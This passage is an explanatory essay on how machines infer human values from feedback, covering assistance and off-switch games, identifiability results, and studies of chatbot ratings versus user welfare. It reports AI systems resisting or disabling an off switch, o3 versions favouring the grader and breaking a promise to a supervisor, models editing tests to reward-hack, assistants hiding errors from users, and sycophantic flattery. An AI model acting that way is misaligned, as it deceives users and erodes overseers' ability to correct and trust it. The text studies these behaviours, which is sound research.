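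In a simulated grid world, a robot that took the reward literally crossed the lava, and one that used inverse reward design went around it. The second robot also planned cautiously, giving extra weight to the worse possibilities. Uncertainty alone might not have kept it off the lava, since lava could have turned out to be good. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid a harmless pavement if Alice had never tested one.

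The same reasoning applies to rewards about people. Suppose a developer tests a companion app only on cheerful users, then rewards it for long conversations. That reward is weak evidence of how the app should treat someone in despair. A system that took the reward literally would keep that person talking, while one that took the limited testing into account would have reason to doubt the reward.

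### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from the person's behaviour, and the person can act in ways that teach the machine. In Russell's example, Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. A robot called Robbie initially treats every split of a dollar between the two as equally likely. Harriet makes two items while Robbie watches, and Robbie then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

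Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10, if she were alone. With Robbie watching, she does better by making one of each, worth $1.00. Robbie would respond to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of $50.60, but it responds to one of each by making 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Harriet gives up 10 cents to show that she is nearly indifferent, and gains 40 cents overall. Robbie never learns her exact prices but makes what it would have made if it had known them.

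A machine that took Harriet's choice as a plain sign of what she likes would conclude that she values the two items equally. Robbie interprets her choice correctly because it takes into account that she knows she is being watched. Like Harriet, users of a recommendation feed may be acting on that knowledge when they skip a video they want to see to avoid getting more like it.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

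Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring these ideas together in one formula. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have been shown. The machine links each option to a way it could behave and assumes that

P(choice c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour linked to option c, and the sum runs over all the options. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF.

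| Feedback | Options the machine assumes | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The chosen one is probably better |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The one demonstrated is probably among the best |
| Switching the machine off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping is probably better than what it was about to do |
| Reward or punishment | Approving or disapproving | Its behaviour was probably better or worse than the person expected |
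| Written reward function | Every function the designer might have written | This one probably leads to good behaviour where the designer tested it |

Jeon and colleagues even count the state of a room as evidence of what people care about. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody cares about tidiness, because somebody had to line them up. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this approach to model demonstrations, comparisons and switching the machine off.

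The row on reward and punishment matters for people like the resigned man in the damp room. If he expects very little, his approval shows only that the machine exceeded his low expectations. A machine that modelled those expectations would infer less from his thumbs-up than one that treated it as evidence that his life was going well.

The machine can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a person's choice should change its beliefs. Suppose the heating system is 80% sure that the occupant likes a warm room. Heating is worth 1 if the occupant does and −2 if not, while leaving the heating off is worth 0 either way. The expected value of heating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so the system turns the heating on. The occupant then switches it off.

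With β equal to 1, an occupant who likes warmth would do this with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or 0.27, and one who dislikes it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The probability that the occupant dislikes warmth is now

(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 0.45.

The expected value of heating is now 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2), or −0.35, so the system should leave it off. A machine that lost reward every time somebody switched the heating off might instead learn to hide the switch.

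The size of the update depends on β. If the system assumed a more careful occupant, with β equal to 3, the probability of disliking warmth would rise to 84%. With β equal to 0, it would stay at 20%. A machine with a mistaken model of how people choose will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from accurate feedback.

### The value of asking

A machine that doesn't know what somebody wants can also ask. The off-switch game, developed by Russell and several co-authors, shows the value of asking. In the game, a robot named Robbie could book Harriet into an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her, after subtracting the price, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Robbie can book at once, drop the idea, or propose the booking and let Harriet switch Robbie off.

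Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If Robbie proposes the booking, there is a 40% chance that Harriet won't want it and will switch Robbie off, which is worth 0. There is a 60% chance that she will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 8 more than booking at once, because Harriet prevents the bad bookings, which would be worth −20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8).

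A robot with these aims has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If Harriet always decides correctly, proposing an action to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. Asking also takes up her time, so in this example Robbie should book without asking if the interruption would make her worse off by more than 8.

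*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. One is that it might not value learning. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never makes decisions worse on average, but only for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating takes too much computation for most realistic problems, so real machines will only approximate it. Some developers may also want machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. The same kind of caution kept the robot out of the lava, so a designer may have to trade that protection against the machine's willingness to defer.

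Neth's other reason is that Harriet's answer may not reflect what she really wants. She could mishear the question, deceive herself or lie. Suppose the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40. Proposing it first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Robbie should book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Robbie should ask unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. A confident machine therefore needs much more reliable answers than a very unsure one to have reason to defer.

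Resisting being switched off is sensible if the machine's confidence is justified. Russell agrees that a self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. But a machine's confidence depends partly on its prior, and Neth points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare developers from specifying people's preferences correctly in advance.

Russell shows how a bad prior can stop a machine from learning what a person wants. If Robbie is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, but she values them at 12, it will eventually become certain that she values them at 25 and will have no reason to ask her. Russell recommends never ruling out a possible preference, though he knew of no working system that could do this for an unlimited range of preferences.

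Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thinks a machine that stops asking is a problem only if its beliefs are wrong. He also notes that the game ends as soon as Harriet decides, whereas a real machine would go on working. It might disable its switch, do nothing harmful, and watch her until it knew enough to be useful. Shah doesn't think this would be catastrophic, but it means uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee a working off switch.

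### What today's systems learn

In RLHF, only the reward model treats people's choices as evidence, much as Jeon and colleagues describe. The language model is typically trained on the reward model's scores without any measure of how uncertain they are. This training doesn't give it a set of hypotheses about what users want, or a reason to ask users. If it asks clarifying questions, it may do so only because such replies scored well.

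A language model trained with reward isn't necessarily trying to get a high score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward changes a model but need not become its goal. In common training algorithms, a high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The robot's computations are probably about trash, so training strengthens those. The robot could later discover that the button produces reward and still not be inclined to press it, because training never strengthened computations aimed at pressing it.

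One objection is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward, such as putting trash in bins. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make this their main goal. On this view, a trained model may just have habits that used to earn reward, which would make it neither of the two machines described at the start of this section. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that language models already know a great deal from earlier training, so they could think about reward early on and have those thoughts strengthened. He treats the question as one for experiments.

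*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments, carried out at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI. When a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what the developers intend. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that the two conflicted. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If the copies then wrote code differently, the difference showed whether the grader or the leadership had more influence on the model.

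The team first checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The team then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

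Another test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so only the belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

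Reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed, also seems to encourage this tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained an open-weight OpenAI model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In a test of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

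These results make it harder to dismiss reward-seeking as a theoretical worry, but they don't refute Turner. They show that some models act on beliefs about what earns reward, but the models could be doing so because they value reward itself or because it serves some other goal. The evidence that this behavior grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

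The late version of o3 uses evidence to learn about the grader. Making a machine uncertain about its reward won't help people if the machine resolves that uncertainty by working out what the grader will score highly. Højmark and colleagues warn that more training may not correct this, because a model that predicts the grader accurately gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. The graders in these tests scored code, but the same problem could arise with ratings from people. A chatbot that predicts which replies will get a thumbs-up would look just like one that tries to help, until it met a user who approved of something harmful.

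## What must be assumed about people to read their feedback correctly?

A machine cannot learn what people value from their feedback, however much it collects, unless it assumes something about how they produce it. The noisy-choice formula behind RLHF, in which people usually but not always pick the option they value more, provides such an assumption, even though it is only roughly true.

### One smoker, three explanations

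Suppose a machine has watched the smoker for so long that it can predict exactly when she will light a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it still can't tell what she values. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and blind spots. The machine observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same policy.

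A smoker may be rational and value smoking. She may be anti-rational, always doing what she values least, and hate smoking. Or she may value nothing, and have a planner that makes her smoke whatever her reward function is. All three explanations fit everything she has done, and so does any other reward function when paired with a planner that ignores rewards. Watching her in new situations won't help, since the anti-rational smoker would behave like the rational one in every situation. A machine learning from her behaviour has no safe choice, because whatever it does for her, under some reward function that fits her behaviour the result would be at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

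When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation here. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three explanations above come close to this minimum. For the rational one, a programmer can write "reward 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else" and add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of her values and biases would need far more detail, such as how strongly each cue tempts her. The exact opposite of that account would be almost as simple as the account itself, because reversing both the values and the planner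 takes only two minus signs.

The claim that a realistic account must be long is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. The argument about minus signs is harder to rebut, because even if somebody found a short and realistic theory of human bias, simplicity would be no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, or beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that a person who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. A machine can't derive such assumptions from behaviour, so its designers have to supply them. The designers will have to take sides, though, because people don't share all of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in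 which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about which of two risky choices was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that even assuming human values take the form of a utility function is a moral commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". That may be right, but some commitments are much safer than others. Hardly anyone would object to a machine that assumes people aren't always trying to defeat their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will suffice.

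### What ideal data can settle

Even if people followed the noisy-choice formula exactly and the machine had unlimited data, some things about their reward function would remain unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies these for several kinds of feedback.

Demonstrations leave open any change to the reward of the form

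R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, γ the discount factor and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state. Without discounting, this is like paying someone 5 for entering a room and charging them 5 for leaving it. The payments cancel out, so they don't affect which behaviour is best, and the machine doesn't need to know about them. Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same gap. One of their remedies, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state.

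A more serious gap appears when circumstances change. Suppose a diner always orders the daily special, which is equally likely to be fish or meat. Her orders show what the special is worth to her on average, but not whether she likes both dishes or loves fish and dislikes meat. If the restaurant stops serving fish, a machine that learned from her orders can't tell whether she will still want the special. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment can be almost anything in another where actions have different consequences.

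If people compare short stretches of behaviour of every kind, including with no behaviour at all, their noisy choices determine the reward of every possible step. This works only because people make mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the person should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the person should not. In both cases, someone who never makes mistakes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so their comparisons don't show whether to gamble. Someone who follows the noisy-choice formula makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger, so their error rate reveals how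 much winning is worth. The machine therefore relies on the exact pattern of people's mistakes, which is probably the least realistic part of the formula.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

When people compare clips of a robot or a game, the usual method assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

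Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the return that the best behaviour would bring from a given state. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. If it drives two steps towards the destination, it loses 2 points and ends where V is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it drives two steps away, it also loses 2 points but ends where V is −7, for a regret of 4. A machine that assumes people add up rewards would expect them to be indifferent between the clips. If they judge by regret, the noisy-choice formula predicts that 98% will choose the first.

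Comparisons based on summed rewards also can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from one of +1 per step when the clips are equally long. A van trained with +1 per step would earn the most reward by never arriving. But Knox and colleagues prove that a machine given unlimited comparisons based on regret will always recover a reward under which the right behaviour is best.

They tested both models on people recruited online, who learned to play a delivery game and then compared pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, giving the choices people made a typical probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for summed rewards and 50% (0.69) for coin flips. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were fewer than about 100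 preferences to learn from, though both models always did well with about 180 or more.

The regret model is better, but it still leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The game also suited the regret model, because participants knew what every outcome was worth and could usually recognise bad driving, whereas a user comparing two replies about a divorce isn't told what each outcome is worth.

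### What people think the system can do

The regret model assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead imagine what the system they are judging would do. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is best for a perfect driver, but the inland road is better for a clumsy one. If people overestimate how well the system drives, they will prefer the cliff road, and training on their preferences may send the car over the edge.

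Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. After the researchers removed inattentive participants and made the groups equal, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study therefore shows that beliefs about a system can influence feedback, but not that they usually influence it much.

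A simulation tested whether a judge's beliefs about a system's abilities affect training. The system learned to cross a grid with cliffs, using preferences generated by a simulated judge. When the system could act perfectly, it scored 7.9 on average if the judge knew this and 3.5 if the judge thought it acted at random half the time. When it did act at random half the time, it scored −7.4 with an accurate judge and −8.5 with one who thought it was perfect. But a system that acted at random 10% of the time did better with a judge who thought it was perfect than with an accurate one.

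The recommended remedy is to show people typical examples of what the system does before asking for their preferences. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate feedback by showing only the system's successes.

### Seeing only part of what happened

People can also be wrong about what the system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) considers an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log is empty, the user doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

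Suppose, for illustration, that not trying is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −6, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user won't know to fix it. A trusting user who sees a silent log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the outcome at 0.25 × (−8) = −2. This is higher than the −6 for a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors even though this is worse for the user. The incentive would disappear if the user thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%.

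In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, a system raises its apparent performance by making people overestimate it more than they would if it behaved as well as possible. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the system makes people underestimate it less than they would under the best possible behaviour, but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A distrustful user can cause overjustification. For example, if the user assumes that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to produce long logs nobody wants to read.

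They prove that in their model, if what a person sees is fully determined by what happened and standard RLHF selects a behaviour that isn't the best, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that people follow the noisy-choice formula given their beliefs, but not that the system intends to deceive anyone.

A machine that knew what people saw and believed could correct for this. In four toy cases with simulated people, standard RLHF learned bad behaviour every time, while a version that accounted for the person's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the case that still failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. Comparisons therefore revealed only the average value of the two outcomes, as the diner's orders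 did for fish and meat, and no model of the user could separate the two values.

### Treating a means as an end

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them only for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would rather it found a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this seemingly minor error can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

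Their example has three states. In the common state, a machine receives a reward of 0. At each step it can try to reach the instrumental goal, a means to something better, but it succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal the reward is −1, and the machine can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which brings a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. For a marathon runner, the three states might be waiting for a place in a race, running the race in pain, and finishing.

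With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a machine that always moves on completes a cycle in 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The cycle totals −1 + 100 = 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which gives −1 per step.

People who look ahead will still be pleased to see the machine reach the instrumental goal, because the terminal goal comes next. From the instrumental goal, the machine collects 99 over two steps and is back in the common state. Two average steps would have brought 1.94, so being at the instrumental goal is worth 99 − 1.94 = 97.06 more than being in the common state. Now suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% this value:

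| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value relative to the common state | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1.94 | 99.97 |

Under the learned reward, which looks almost right, a full cycle brings 1.94 + 99.97 = 101.91 over 102 steps, or about 1.00 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal brings 1.94 per step. The machine therefore stays at the instrumental goal and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

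With these numbers, any share above about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the final reward is large enough and the machine can reach it only rarely. They also show that the confusion could arise if people compare single steps by where they lead, but the machine assumes they judge only the immediate reward. The machine then learns the value and treats all of it as reward.

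Reading feedback correctly depends on how people look ahead. Marklund and colleagues cite later work by Knox and others on a machine that wrongly treats judgements of regret as rewards. In theory this error does no harm, because the best actions all have zero regret and every other action has more. In experiments, where the machine learned these judgements only approximately, it often performed badly.

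In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, a system trained on a learned reward similarly stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. A system that had learned to value each short success might never ask for more than a minute, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

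The therapist example is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases. For the danger to arise, the final goal must be hard to reach frequently, and the machine must be able to stay at a step that is valuable only because of what it leads to. Therapy and education often meet both conditions, since a good outcome ends the need for the service.

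### Do better models of people help?

Developers can respond to these problems by modelling people more accurately. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a fix for the last one. The machine scores a clip by adding its rewards to the value of the clip's final state, and it learns the rewards and the values separately. But no model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough.

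Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. Their example is contrived, because it needs a person whose biases affect exactly the actions the machine happened to observe. They also prove that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, so halving the gap halves the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. It fails in some simple navigation problems. But in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including tests with real players, small errors in the model did not cause large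 errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluding that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what would guarantee a small error, while Hong and colleagues show when to expect one. The result from Hong and colleagues is therefore of little help to a developer who needs a guarantee.

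Some wrong assumptions about people are more important to fix than others. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people followed the noisy-choice formula did far more damage to inference than the irrationality itself. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a large one further on. A machine that models this limited foresight can allow for it, but one that models the person as having seen both rewards will infer that the larger one isn't worth much to them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with mistakes about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the machine infers the opposite of what the person wants, as when it wrongly counts a dry room among the resigned man's options and infers that he likes damp.

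Combining several kinds of feedback might also help, since one kind can resolve ambiguities in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that this works whenever two sources are ambiguous in different ways. They add that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways, so watching people in several environments may be more useful than asking them in several formats.

In ten simulated driving and robotics tasks, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of what is good or bad, and comparisons between such descriptions. The two kinds based on descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task, and in some tasks every kind fell well short of training on the true reward. No people took part in the experiment. The researchers computed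 all the feedback from a known reward function, sometimes adding random noise, so they couldn't show whether the biases in people's ratings differ from those in their corrections.

The tests with real people had a similar advantage, because Knox and colleagues told their players what each outcome was worth in dollars and could then check whether the machine had recovered those amounts. Outside the laboratory, nobody can look up what a cigarette or a dry room is worth to someone. A developer can therefore check how well a model predicts people's choices, but not whether it has correctly separated their values from their mistakes.

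## Do people's ratings of AI systems track how well those people fare?

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have compared users' ratings of chatbots with other signs of welfare, such as mood some weeks later, regret, or willingness to mend a quarrel. In spring 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also unintentionally encountered the question of whether ratings track welfare.

### The GPT-4o update

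In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight on each signal shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably added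 to the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good before launch, though none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how two versions do with real users, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

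The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied on the same kind of signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement whether or not users are better off. The testers were few, but their unease deserved more weight than their number alone would justify, because it came from a source other than user feedback and usage.

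OpenAI said in a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is plausible, but neither post compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown. User feedback also helped expose the problem. The update reached everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI's monitoring of usage and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong.

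### Advice about a quarrel

The GPT-4o case shows that a company can misread approval, but it has no control group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran controlled experiments on the same behaviour. They first measured how common it was in 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

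The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

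Participants who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. These effects did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or when participants were told that the reply came from a person.

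They nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report figures for one of the imagined-dispute experiments and for the live conversations. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to take the user's side.

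An exploratory analysis in the preprint suggests why participants might not have noticed a problem. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view, so participants were less likely to be shown that perspective before judging the advice.

These experiments measured intentions just after a single conversation and didn't check who later apologised. In the live conversations, no outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A missing apology also partly harms the other person, who doesn't rate the chatbot. The results are good evidence that ratings can reward advice that is bad for a relationship, but weaker evidence that the raters themselves were worse off.

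### A month with a warm chatbot

A first impression may also wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user. The researchers made the model warmer by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and colder by subtracting that pattern. This let them control the model's warmth more precisely than written instructions would have.

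Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot and a subject to discuss, either personal and emotional topics or UK politics. They rated the chatbot after every conversation, answered questions about attachment every week, and filled in health questionnaires before and after the month. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100, and health is in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ.

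| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| Helpful, average over the month | No significant difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 SD) |
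| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (0.04 SD) |

The gap in engagement narrowed because participants gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, where a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage. The moderately warm version got the highest ratings, though, not the warmest.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as they found it less appealing. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues used this sadness to measure wanting, and ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was to measure liking. By these measures, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate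 that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and sadness at the end of a conversation is a rough measure of wanting.

None of this made a detectable difference to participants' health. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The warm versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, but that advantage also shrank over the month. A system rewarded for engagement would have learned to be warm without making its users detectably healthier.

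The randomised comparison is between kinds of chatbot, so it can't show whether using any chatbot for a month is better than using none. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group or the month-long one. The participants came from the general population, so the results may not hold for people in a crisis.

The ratings of helpfulness are the most encouraging part of the trial because they agreed with the health questionnaires in two comparisons, while the ratings of likeability did not. Participants found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful, and this judgement stayed stable over the month. People who discussed emotional topics found the chatbot about 2 points more likeable than those who discussed politics, but 4 points less helpful, and they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health,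 by 0.06 SD.

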